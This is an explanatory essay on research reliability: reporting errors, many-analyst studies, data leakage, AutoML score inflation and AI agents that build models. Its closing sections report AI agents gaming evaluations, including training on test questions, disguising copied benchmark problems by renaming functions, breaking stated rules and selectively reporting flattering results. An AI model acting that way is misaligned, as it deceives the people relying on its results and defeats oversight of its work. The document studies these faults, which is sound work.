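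One of the statements was that if the experiment were repeated many times, 99% of the repeats would be significant. In fact, if the true effect were exactly the size observed, a repeat with the same sample size would be significant about 73% of the time, and less often if luck had inflated the first result. Someone who believes the 99% figure has little reason to repeat a study or doubt a surprising result.

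This gap in knowledge is real and relevant to whether people notice weak results. But the teachers shared it, so the students could have learned the same mistakes in lectures, without using a computer. The study also had no comparison group from before statistical packages came into use, and accepting a false statement on a questionnaire is not the same as getting an analysis wrong.

### Reporting errors from 1985 to 2013

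If easier software led to more careless work, errors should have become more common as the software spread. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) provide the best long series of data on this in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. They built statcheck, a program that finds test results written in psychology's standard format in an article and recalculates each p-value from the other numbers reported with it.

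For example, an article might report a t-statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value below 0.05. The recalculated p-value is 0.055, but statcheck accepts the result because the t-statistic could have been as high as 2.05 before rounding, which would give a p-value just under 0.05. It flags an inconsistency only when rounding can't explain the difference. Statcheck classifies a flagged inconsistency as gross if the reported and recalculated p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.05, since that may change the conclusion.

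The team ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals and extracted 258,105 p-values from the 16,695 that had any in a readable form. About one p-value in ten was inconsistent, and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. Half of the articles contained at least one inconsistency, and one in eight contained a gross one.

In the five journals that covered the whole period from 1985 to 2013, the average article's shares of inconsistent and grossly inconsistent p-values stayed level or fell. In two of these journals, however, more articles contained at least one inconsistency over time because they reported more tests, averaging 10 to 15 results in 1985 and around 30 in 2013. Articles in those two journals had more errors each, even though each number was no less reliable than before. This fits the worry about volume better than the worry about skill.

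The series starts in 1985, when psychologists had already been using SPSS for well over a decade, so it misses the arrival of statistical packages and mostly covers the move to personal computers and menus. Nuijten and colleagues cite an earlier study by Leggett and others, which found more inconsistencies in two psychology journals in 2005 than in 1965. That period includes the arrival of the first packages, but the study used far fewer results, and many things besides software changed over those 40 years.

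Statcheck also detects only one kind of mistake. It would miss a wrong choice of test, or a test run on the wrong patients, as long as the reported numbers were consistent. The trend could even stay flat while skill changed, if packages prevented arithmetic slips but less trained users made more copying errors. Some of what statcheck flags is also trivial. When the team compared the program with a hand check of 49 articles, 11 of the 56 inconsistencies it flagged were p-values given as ".000". A p-value can't be exactly zero, but SPSS prints very small ones that way, and authors copy them.

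The direction of the errors is more revealing than the trend. Among p-values reported as significant, 1.56% were grossly inconsistent, compared with 0.97% of those reported as not significant. Nuijten and colleagues suggest that authors may deliberately round p-values down or fail to double-check results they hoped for, or that journals may favor significant results, including those produced by chance errors. None of these explanations requires a lack of statistical skill.

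### Experts with the same data

Skill might matter more in choosing an analysis than in copying out the results. In *Many analysts, one data set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams each chose how to analyse the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Their estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

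Silberzahn and colleagues reported that neither the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, nor other participants' ratings of each analysis readily explained the spread in results. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, another multi-analyst study, describes two later re-analyses of the football data that complicate this conclusion. One found that the teams had interpreted the question in four different ways. The other found that results were more similar among analyses that peers had more confidence in, which suggests that expertise may have mattered.

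A larger experiment removed the pressure to find something publishable. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. All researchers who finished became co-authors whatever they found. The teams produced estimates from 1,253 models. A little over half were indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. The teams' own verdicts split as well: 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 said that these data could not test it. (Some teams gave separate verdicts for two measures of immigration.)

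The organisers recorded 107 common choices and traits, from the statistical method to the researchers' experience and opinions. The design choices explained 2.6% of the variation in the estimates and the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%, and more skilled teams did not converge on an answer.

This result doesn't tell us how beginners would have done. Among the participants, 83% had taught data analysis, so the study compared experts with people who had slightly more expertise. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, also objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses, since they could combine different measures of immigration with six outcomes, from jobs to housing. A team that studied pensions and a team that studied unemployment could get different results and both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, respond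 that they wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than find the best test.

The football and immigration questions may also have been unusually open to interpretation. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) avoided choosing a contentious question by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. For each study, at least five analysts re-examined one claim, making 504 re-analyses. Of these, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. All the analysts supported the original claim for 34 of the 100 studies.

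Aczel and colleagues found no sign that less expert analysts were more likely to disagree, although most participants rated their own expertise near the top of the scale. Analyses that peer reviewers rated high quality agreed with the original conclusion no more often than those rated medium quality. Study design seemed to matter more. Claims from experiments held up more often than claims from observational data, where analysts have more decisions to make.

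The new estimates also tended to be smaller than the originals, with a median of 0.35 standard deviations against 0.43. If the original researchers had only lacked skill, their mistakes would probably have pushed some estimates up and others down. A shift in one direction fits better with the original researchers preferring strong results, though the re-analysts may also have preferred to find something new.

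All these studies measure disagreement, which is not the same as error. Two competent people can choose different control variables for good reasons. Colleagues who would never choose the same model might still spot a reversed column in each other's code.

### Mistakes when the right answer is known

Another experiment by Breznau's group comes closer to measuring errors. In *The reliability of replications* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2025), 85 teams tried to reproduce the numbers in a published study of immigration and social policy. The organisers had already reproduced those numbers in two different programs, so they knew what the teams should find. They randomly assigned each team to receive either the original paper and its code or only a description of the methods.

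Teams with the code got both the direction and the statistical significance right in 96% of their results, compared with 89% for teams without it. Exact agreement was less common, at 77% with the code and 48% without it. Only 14 teams got every number to within 1%, and all of them had the code.

The organisers then read each team's work to find out what had gone wrong. They found 29 clear mistakes in 24 teams, including copying a block of code without changing the variable name, swapping the survey years 1996 and 2006, and setting every value of an outcome to zero. Thirty-nine teams, including some of those 24, made slightly different choices from the original researchers. For instance, some counted people who help in a family business as outside the labour force, when the original study counted them as part-time workers. Only three teams appeared not to know the method or the software well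 enough. The errors were mostly slips and undocumented choices, and people who understood the statistics made them too.

Teams that said they had stronger statistical skills were not clearly more successful, while those that found the task difficult did worse. These comparisons are exploratory, and the teams rated both their skill and the difficulty themselves. Guaranteed co-authorship may also have made people less careful than they would be with their own research.

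Nobody could rerun four teams' analyses in full because part of each was missing. Some teams had prepared their data by clicking through SPSS menus without saving the commands, and others had not kept a step. A menu can produce the same table as a typed command, but a reviewer cannot see a wrong click unless the user saves a record.

A second person who runs the code can find errors that its authors missed. In the earlier immigration experiment, no team chose to revise its results, even after seeing everyone else's. Some results changed only after the organisers failed to reproduce them and told the teams that they had made coding mistakes or had run a different model from the one they intended.

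Reproducing a study's numbers isn't always enough to find its errors, however. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, examined whether politics had influenced the answers of 71 of the immigration teams. An earlier version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reports that pro-immigration teams found more favourable effects and that peers gave lower scores to the methods of teams with strong views on either side. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the published numbers, but then found that a fault in how the analysis coded its variables had excluded 80 data points from four teams. Those points contradicted the hypothesis, and when they were restored, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant.

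This was a silent failure in a paper about research quality, by an author who had helped run the original experiment. Finding it required people who knew the data well enough to ask which rows were missing.

### Leakage in 17 fields

Predictive modelling offers clearer examples of error, because many forms of data leakage are wrong whatever the analyst's preferences. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 reviews of published models from 17 fields, which had found leakage in 294 papers. The project's later count is more than twice as high.

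Their eight types of leakage could each occur in the hospital readmission model:

| What goes wrong | Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data mix | No test set | The analyst scores the model on the stays it learned from |
| | Preparing all the data together | The analyst fills in missing laboratory results with averages from all 10,000 stays, then holds back a fifth |
| | Choosing predictors from all the data | The analyst picks the 20 columns most closely related to readmission, then holds back a fifth |
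| | Duplicates | The same stay appears twice, once in each part |
| The model uses a predictor it shouldn't have | Illegitimate predictor | The table includes the return code |
| The test data do not match the claim | Testing on the past | The model learns from 2024 stays and the analyst tests it on 2022 stays |
| | Related records | One patient's stays fall into both parts, though the claim is about new patients |
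| | Biased test sample | The analyst tests the model at one hospital and makes a claim about all hospitals |

Some of these are textbook errors, while others are still research problems. For instance, related records are hard to separate when nobody knows how they are related.

Choosing predictors before setting aside test data can make pure noise look useful. Suppose there are 100 patients, half of whom return, and 1,000 columns of coin tosses. By luck, the best column will match the outcome for about 66 of the patients. If the analyst picks that column first and then holds back 20 patients as a test, it will match about 66% of those 20 as well, but it will be right only half the time for new patients. If the analyst had held back the 20 patients first and chosen the column using the other 80, it would have matched around 50% of the test patients. The correct and incorrect programs contain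 the same steps in a different order, and both run without a warning.

The total of 294 comes from reviews by people who were looking for problems, so it is not a rate or a random sample. It probably misses many cases, since most reviewers read only the papers and not the code. The later figure may be higher partly because more people looked.

Kapoor and Narayanan also re-analysed the data from the 12 civil-war papers with the errors corrected. The four papers with leakage had all appeared in top-ten journals in political science or international relations. One had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two had wrongly reused a filled-in dataset, and one had used predictors that were proxies for the outcome. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to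 0.01.

Nine of the 12 papers also compared models without reporting any significance test or margin of error. One tested its model on data with only 11 outbreaks of war and reported an AUROC of 0.85. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that result, so the model might have been anywhere from mediocre to excellent.

Inadequate expertise is one of their five explanations for failures like these, along with exaggerated ideas of what is predictable, hype and publication bias, a lack of standard tests, and missing code or data. They also suggest that ready-made tools, which let people build models without expertise in machine learning, have helped the errors spread. That is plausible, particularly for textbook errors such as having no test set, but their survey did not compare users of such tools with people who wrote their own code.

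### Low skill, incentives and weak review

Low skill probably does lead researchers to make more errors, since the misread p-values and the textbook forms of leakage are hard to explain otherwise. Incentives then influence which errors survive. An analyst whose readmission model scores 0.50 will look for a bug, because everyone else gets at least 0.60, but one whose model scores 0.80 has a result to publish and less reason to look. This would explain why the leaks in the civil-war literature were in exactly the four papers that claimed a breakthrough, and why gross reporting errors are more common among significant results.

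Better incentives alone would not make researchers agree, since the immigration teams reached widely different results even though their authorship was guaranteed. Much of that spread came from teams choosing among many defensible methods. More training might not reduce the spread, and it is not obvious that it should. If a conclusion depends on a debatable choice, readers are better off knowing that than having every analyst make the same choice out of habit.

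Peer review seems to have been a weak barrier against this. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that journals often don't require authors to show reviewers their code or data, and reviewers who do receive them rarely have time to rerun the analysis. Even an expert on leakage could miss it because the paper never describes how missing values were filled in.

None of these studies varied how easy the software was to use, so they cannot show whether easier tools caused the errors or made people worse at finding them. The 2025 reproduction experiment did record which program each team used. Among the teams that had the original code, Stata users made fewer errors than the rest. But that code was written in Stata, so they may have done better only because they could read it. Only four of the 85 teams used SPSS, which can be run from menus, and that is too few to draw conclusions about menu-based software.

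## Automated machine learning tools and the errors their users miss

A statistical package fits the model its user asks for, while an AutoML tool also chooses the model, by training many candidates and keeping the ones with the best validation scores. It takes over several steps that researchers in the leakage surveys got wrong, such as setting test data aside. But because the tool selects candidates only by score, it will also keep one whose score is high for a bad reason.

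### From a table to a model

*Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) presented a tool to help non-experts choose among the methods in WEKA, a free machine learning package. The tool searched through 39 methods and their settings, such as how many levels of yes-or-no questions a decision tree may have. It searched both together because a method that does badly with one setting may do best with another.

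Researchers call this problem combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization, or CASH ("hyperparameter" is the technical word for a setting that training does not learn). *Put CASH on Bandits* (2025) credits the definition to Thornton's team. With cross-validation, the tool looks for

(A*, λ*) = arg min over A and λ of (1/k) × [L₁(A, λ) + L₂(A, λ) + … + Lₖ(A, λ)]

Here A is a method, λ is a set of values for its settings, and L is the loss, a measure of error such as 1 − AUROC. "Arg min" means the pair of A and λ with the smallest average loss. With k = 5, the tool splits the hospital's 10,000 stays into five parts of 2,000. It trains the candidate on four parts, measures its loss on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The average of the five losses is the candidate's validation score.

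Trying every combination would take too long, so tools test only some, and they differ mainly in how they pick the next candidate. A random search draws settings by chance. Bayesian optimization, which Auto-WEKA used, fits a statistical model to the scores so far and tries the settings that look most promising. Genetic programming alters and recombines the best candidates. Many tools then combine several good models, whose errors partly cancel out. Auto-sklearn, a popular free tool, returned a combination of 50 models by default, according to Xanthopoulos in *A Qualitative, Quantitative and User-based Methodology of Automated Machine Learning Systems Evaluation*.

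In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) describe how they built Orcetra, a small tool that makes many decisions on the way to a finished model. It drops columns that look like identifiers, fills gaps in numeric columns with the median, turns categories into numbers and holds back a fifth of the rows. If the outcome has at most 20 distinct values, it treats the task as classification. It then trains a fixed set of standard models and spends the remaining time on variants, mostly of whichever type is performing best. If the steps run in the order Zhang and Zhao list them, the medians come from all the rows, including those held back, which is a mild form of leakage. A user who sees only the finished model would have no reason to suspect it.

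### What the tool leaves to the user

The formula takes the table, the outcome column and the loss as given. Someone has to supply them, or accept a default.

| Decision | In the readmission example | What a wrong choice can do |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Does a planned return count? | The model flags patients with scheduled chemotherapy |
| Data | Which columns were complete by discharge? | The return code gets in |
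| Split | Random rows, or separate patients and years? | One patient's stays fall into both training and test data |
| Metric | What should the score reward? | The search picks a model that is no use to the nurses |
| Purpose | Who will act on the prediction, and when? | The risk figure arrives after the patient has gone home |

Orcetra's default metric for a yes-or-no outcome is accuracy, the share of correct predictions. With a readmission rate of 13.9%, a model that predicts that no patient will be readmitted is 86.1% accurate. A search that maximises accuracy could choose a model very close to that one, which would give the nurses few or no patients to phone.

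Users also do much of the data preparation by hand. Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Whither AutoML?*, interviewed 16 people who had used AutoML in their jobs. On average, they spent about half their time preparing data and did roughly 80% of the preparation tasks manually. Several said this work depends on subject knowledge that nobody could write into a tool.

### Why a search favours leakage

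Suppose the hospital's tool tries one candidate that uses the return code and another that does not. The validation loss is about 0.025 for the first and 0.30 for the second, so the search keeps the candidate with the leak. The formula does not distinguish a column that predicts the outcome from one that records it. Cross-validation does not fix this, and neither did a single held-back set.

Searching can make a leak worse. Auto-WEKA also searches over which columns to use, and once the return code is included, age and diagnosis add almost nothing to the score, so the search may drop them. The hospital would then have a model with no useful inputs when the return code is blank.

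A wide search is also more likely to find a leak that a simple model would miss. Suppose the table records how many days passed between discharge and the next change to the patient's record. A readmission causes a change within 30 days, while other patients' records change either on the day of discharge, when a clerk corrects the bill, or months later at a check-up. Logistic regression fits a steady rise or fall in risk, so it would gain little from this column. A decision tree can single out the range from 1 to 30 days. The limits of logistic regression would partly protect an analyst who fitted only that model, but a tool that tries both will choose the tree.

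Some tools check for leaks and warn the user. One of Xin's interviewees, a data scientist at a travel company, said their tool detected leakage only when a column had "like a 99.99% correlation" with the outcome. This is one user's impression from 2019 or 2020, and other products may have stricter checks. But a check with that threshold would miss even the return code, whose correlation with readmission is about 0.97. The two heart-disease columns that inflated scores by 0.05 would be even further from triggering a warning.

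Lowering the threshold would catch more leaks, but it would also flag legitimate predictors. Last year's sales may correlate at 0.97 with this year's, and a shop knows last year's sales in time to use them. A correlation cannot show when a value became available, so the warning can only prompt a person to check the column.

### How much the winner's score exaggerates

Even with a clean table, the best validation score tends to be too high. Each score is an estimate with some random error, and the highest one probably reflects good luck as well as good settings.

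Suppose that all the candidates have a true AUROC of 0.700, and that each score has a standard error of 0.01, which is roughly right for cross-validation on the hospital's 10,000 stays. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the winner's expected excess depends only on how many candidates there are:

| Candidates | Expected score of the winner | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.715 | 0.015 |
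| 100 | 0.725 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.739 | 0.039 |

A common approximation for the excess is σ√(2 ln K), where σ is the standard error and K is the number of candidates. It slightly overestimates the excess, giving 0.037 for 1,000 candidates.

In practice the errors are not independent, because the tool scores every candidate on the same rows. If those rows contain many easy cases, all the scores rise together, so only the part of the error that differs between candidates can help one of them win. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.96, for example, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − 0.96) = 0.2, which reduces it from 0.032 to about 0.006. Zhang and Zhao recorded every candidate's score on the test data and found that the effect reached 0.27 percentage points of accuracy, about a fifth of what the formula predicted.

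The researchers investigated the problem because their own results had been wrong. In their original comparison, Orcetra beat two established tools, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 57.1% of 513 datasets. But Orcetra had scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best result, whereas its rivals used the test data only once. Orcetra included code to set aside validation data, but the search never called it. Orcetra also exceeded its 60-second limit, taking a median of 120 seconds.

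After fixing both faults, Zhang and Zhao reran 143 of the datasets. Orcetra's share of wins on these fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and it was no longer significantly better than either rival. Picking winners on the test data accounted for only 4.8 percentage points of the drop, and extra computing time accounted for most of the rest. The faults had triggered no warning and had produced a plausible lead of a point or two on many datasets. The developers missed them at first even though they had written all 1,661 lines of the program, but knowing the program also let them trace the cause.

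The effect appears wherever people rank many noisy scores. One method in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) corrects for it in language-model leaderboards, lowering the top model's score by an average of 1.2 percentage points.

An exaggerated score harms the choice itself when the winner isn't really the best candidate, which sometimes happens. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed the records of seven large tuning studies, which had both validation and test scores for each setting tried. Among runs in which tuning had at some point improved the test result by more than 0.001, the final choice was as good as any earlier leader in about 60% and worse than the default or the first setting tried in about 10%. That last share ranged from almost none in one study to more than 15% in others.

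*Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) describes two standard ways to correct the score. In nested cross-validation, the tool repeats the entire search several times, each time leaving out a different part of the data and testing the winner on that part. The other method needs less computation because it reuses the candidates' predictions from the original search. The tool draws random samples of rows, picks the winner on each sample, scores that winner on the rows left out of the sample, and averages the results. Both methods correct for luck, but neither would lower the score of a model that uses the return code.

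### Do the tools overstate their own performance?

Xanthopoulos tested five AutoML systems from around 2020 on 200 public datasets, half with a yes-or-no outcome and half with a numeric one. Each system had an hour to build a model from half of a dataset's rows. Xanthopoulos then compared the system's estimate of the model's performance with how the model did on the remaining rows.

| System | Average overstatement, yes-or-no outcomes (AUROC) | Average overstatement, numeric outcomes (R²) |
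|---|---|---|
| Auto-sklearn | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| TPOT | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| GAMA | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| H2O | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| JADBio | −0.01 | 0.00 |

(R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for.)

Four of the five tools overstated their performance on average. Only JADBio, a commercial system, corrected for the bias introduced by selecting the best-scoring model, and its estimates were slightly low or about right. But it failed to finish 22 of the 100 numeric tasks. The thesis's supervisor, Ioannis Tsamardinos, also co-founded JADBio, so its good result needs independent confirmation.

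On harder problems, where the model's AUROC on the other half was 0.9 or less, Auto-sklearn's average overstatement rose to 0.11. Some of that rise occurred because Xanthopoulos selected datasets with low test scores, and some of those scores were low by bad luck, which widens the gap.

Schneider and colleagues summarise two other tests. A 2019 study of Auto-sklearn on 17 datasets found that validation scores were often too high on datasets of 1,000 rows or fewer. A 2025 study of 64 datasets found that cross-validation reduced this overestimation compared with a single held-back set. Small datasets are common in medicine and the social sciences, where many users are not machine learning specialists.

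All these tests used held-back rows from the same table, so any leak in the table inflated both scores they compared. The figures therefore measure only the exaggeration that comes from searching. A developer can remove most of that exaggeration with a better procedure, and users would benefit without needing to understand it.

### What experienced users check

The interview studies suggest that experienced users do look for such problems. Most of Xin's 16 interviewees were trained in machine learning, with an average of five years' experience, and only two were novices. Many also built models by hand to check the tool's results. The data scientist who described the leakage warning restructured the data to keep leaks out. Another interviewee, at a small healthcare company, used a tool that reported 94% accuracy, but the model was far less accurate when the team tried it themselves. The team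 spent hours trying to inspect how the model worked, then went back to manual work.

For high-stakes projects, six of the 16 said they switched to building models by hand. One of them could inspect every step of the tool's search but still did not trust the result, saying that nobody could put their signature on a model without "hands-on experience". This view is close to Chan's definition of oversight, which requires understanding as well as control. It also suggests that showing users the hidden steps may not be enough if people learn what the steps mean by carrying them out.

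Six other interviewees said they had learned from the tool, because the record of its search introduced them to new methods or taught them how different models behave. Some also thought the tool guarded against experts' habits by trying models they would never have considered. This suggests that handing over the work does not always reduce people's knowledge, although these interviewees already knew enough to understand the record.

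For *AutoML in The Wild* (2023), Sun, Song and colleagues interviewed 19 AutoML users in 2022. Two described AutoML as a "double black-box" because an opaque process was choosing an opaque model. One platform gave only one performance measure, so its user could not tell which kinds of mistake the model made. A software engineer in finance compared each new set of credit scores with those from the company's previous model and treated a large difference as a sign of trouble. This is a sensible way to check for new faults, but it would miss any that both models shared. It also requires an earlier model, which a newcomer may not have.

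*Enterprise use of AutoML is less automated than you think* (Fiore-Gartland and Crisan, 2021) summarizes interviews at companies of various sizes. AutoML users stressed how hard it was to find and fix errors, and trained data scientists worried that colleagues would "slap together models" without understanding them. The worry is plausible, but AutoML might threaten the jobs of the people who raised it, and the summary gives no count of faulty models. Quaranta, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 162 academic and industry sources from 2017 to 2022 in *A Multivocal Literature Review on the Benefits and Limitations* and concluded that AutoML tools still need skilled users.

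Interviews record what people say they do, and people who volunteer to talk about AutoML may be more careful than most. None of these studies included a task that measured how many errors participants missed.

Experts can also misread the displays meant to help them. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more about tools that chart how each predictor affects a model's output. Data scientists often trusted these tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Many AutoML platforms offer similar charts, in which the return code would stand out as the most important predictor.

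### What novices understand

In Thys, Vanacken and Rovelo Ruiz (2025), *Engineering Trustworthy Automation*, 24 people, eight of whom had never trained a model, used a prototype that trains text classifiers. They had three tasks, in an order that varied by participant: building a fake news detector, building a multi-stage classifier for product descriptions, and working out why a model was performing poorly.

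All 24 participants successfully trained the models, and 22 identified the weakest stage of the product classifier. In the diagnosis task, 17 found the cause, which was that some categories had far more examples than others. The other seven missed it even though they were looking for a problem. Many used the tool's built-in chatbot to diagnose the problem, and several noticed that it gave imprecise or made-up answers.

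Seventeen users said they would use their models in the real world, and their most common reason was a high accuracy or similar score. On a five-point scale, the typical experienced user rated their own understanding of these measures at 5, and the typical novice at 2.5. Those who said no raised better questions. One pointed out that the test data might be too similar to the training data, which is the right concern to raise when checking for a leak between the two.

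Starkova and Howley (2026), in *CoAutoML*, first tested whether 16 self-described novices could give an existing AutoML system the information it needed. Each read a short scenario, such as predicting house prices, and described the input data, the output, the goal, the measure of success and the files. None identified the measure of success correctly, and most of the other descriptions were too vague to use. Unfamiliar vocabulary was part of the problem. For house prices, the expected answer was "RMSE", a measure of the typical size of the errors. One participant wrote about how close the prediction is "to an expected average", which is muddled but shows some grasp of the idea.

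The same people then used Starkova and Howley's own tool, in which users answer plain-language questions and the tool generates the technical description. The median time to a first model was under ten minutes. One participant assigned to predict letter grades built a model that predicted exam scores instead, and the tool trained it anyway. Very few participants tried more than the minimum of two test cases. Afterwards, participants gave a median rating of 6 out of 7 for their confidence in doing such tasks with the tool, but only 3 for their awareness of how the AI made its decisions. The models for the letter-grade task were right only 39% of the time.

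Having to say what they wanted in technical terms used to stop novices, and the tool had removed that obstacle. The obstacle had also kept people who could not name a measure of success from releasing a model. However, Starkova and Howley's participants were only trying out scenarios and might have been more careful with a model that mattered to them.

The design of the screen also affects what users find. Xanthopoulos asked 19 people, mostly amateurs, to complete the same analysis in three commercial tools and report the model's score on the test data. All 19 got it right in one tool, 12 in another and 3 in the third. Since the same people used all three, the difference came from the tools, which have since changed. The task tested whether users could find the score, not whether they could spot an error, but they would need to find the score before they could question it.

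### What the tools prevent

A sound AutoML tool guards against much of this by setting test data aside, choosing the best model without using it, and preparing each part of the data separately. A novice who writes the code by hand has to know about each of these steps, and published researchers have made mistakes in all of them. One of Xin's interviewees said that training models with the tool involved fewer errors, and others valued having a full record of the work, which a reviewer can inspect later.

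This protection covers only what happens inside the tool. If an analyst fills in missing values or picks out promising columns before uploading the table, the tool splits the data too late to keep the test rows from influencing those steps. This seems to be common, since the users interviewed did most of their data preparation outside the tool. The tool also cannot detect that two rows belong to the same patient unless someone gives it that information.

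For many novices, the realistic alternative to AutoML is no model. Whether they are better off with a model they can't fully check depends on how they use it. A farmer who uses a flawed forecast to choose between two fertilisers may lose a little money and will see the result at harvest. A hospital that relies on a flawed model to list which patients to call may take months to notice that the list is always empty.

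None of these user studies compared how many errors people caught in the same flawed data with and without an AutoML tool. Thys and colleagues came closest by giving participants a real fault to diagnose, but all 24 used the tool. A novice who wrote the code by hand might have been just as satisfied with a high accuracy.

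## AI agents that build models, and how much of their work people still review

An AutoML tool needs a table, an outcome column and a score to maximise, but an AI agent can start from a one-sentence request. If the hospital asked an agent for a readmission model, the agent might choose which records to use, write the code that splits the rows, decide between accuracy and AUROC, and train a dozen models. It can therefore make every choice that AutoML leaves to the user, and it might also write the report that many people would rely on to check the work.

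### Ten hours without a supervisor

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests agents on one stage of building a language model. A base model has only learned to continue text, and post-training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. Each agent gets a small base model, a benchmark (a standard test) on which to raise the model's score, one powerful graphics processor and up to ten hours. The agent picks the training data, method and settings, but it may not train the model on the test questions.

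In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a Google model on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The agent measured a starting score of 0%, searched the web for training data and wrote a filter to remove examples that resembled the test. Its first training run used about 203,000 examples and hit a time limit after almost six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a problem with a missing file, and the model then scored 28.7%. After a final run with 30,000 examples, it scored 37.3%. The job took 9 hours 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

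The best agent in the March 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across seven benchmarks. The base models averaged 7.5%, and the versions that their developers had post-trained averaged 51.1%.

### Four faults in automated research

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested for four faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that turn a research idea into a finished paper. For the test, they invented a puzzle that the underlying language models could not have seen online. The task was to sort sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

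Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both chose benchmarks poorly. Each system had to pick four of 20 test datasets without knowing how hard each one was. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, regardless of how the list was ordered. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its picks came from the easiest fifth, compared with 18% when it could not. High previous scores indicated an easy dataset, so its papers would tend to report flattering results.

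To test for leakage, the team randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a model that hadn't trained on the test data could score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth, because it had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own. The papers did not always mention this, so a reader could have mistaken a score of 100%, against a previous best of 80%, for a breakthrough.

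**Misuse of metrics.** The systems could report either or both of two equally valid measures. The researchers had made results on one measure look worse by adding errors to the test labels. Neither system consistently favoured the more flattering measure. When one of the measures came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, but it usually reported both when the order was reversed. The AI Scientist v2 reported other measures instead of these two in 16 of 40 runs.

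The clearest fault was **selective reporting**. Both systems run several experiments and choose one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results now had the best test score. This should not have affected the choice, because picking a winner on test data exaggerates its performance, as Orcetra's developers found. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results before the switch, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

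This last fault comes from the systems' design, which gives the step that picks the winner access to the test scores. Their developers could correct it for every user at once, as the makers of S-PLUS corrected their tolerance. Until they do, each paper may look sound on its own because it omits the experiments that would expose the selection.

To measure how much the code and logs help with checking, Luo and colleagues asked another language model to look for each fault in 200 projects, half of which contained it. When the checker had only the finished paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the code and the logs of the whole process, it was right 74% of the time. For leakage, accuracy rose from 46% to 80%.

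The team had planted some of the faults by hand, and natural ones may be harder to find. People might also do better or worse than the language model. Even with the logs, the checker wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, the checker would give about 78 correct warnings and 270 false alarms per 1,000 projects, and someone would have to sort through them. Still, the main result probably applies to human reviewers too, because even a skilled reviewer can't see an experiment that the paper leaves out.

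### Agents that trained on the test

Those two systems used older language models, but newer agents also make serious errors. In *PostTrainBench*, a language model audited the agents' code and found 23 likely cases of cheating or contamination by five agents, although the agents often stated the relevant rule correctly.

One mistake closely resembles the return code case. The public copy of a benchmark for using software tools has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on it. The data looked safe to use because of the label, and only someone who knew where they came from would have objected.

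Other cases were harder to excuse. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit to the test. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from HumanEval and added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that the rules forbade it to generate training data with OpenAI's models, then did so about four and a half hours later. By then, the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could draw on.

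Opus 4.6 had both the highest average score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. *PostTrainBench* suggests that more capable agents are better at finding ways around the rules. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags, so capability alone cannot explain the flags. The auditor may also have missed some violations or flagged runs that broke no rules.

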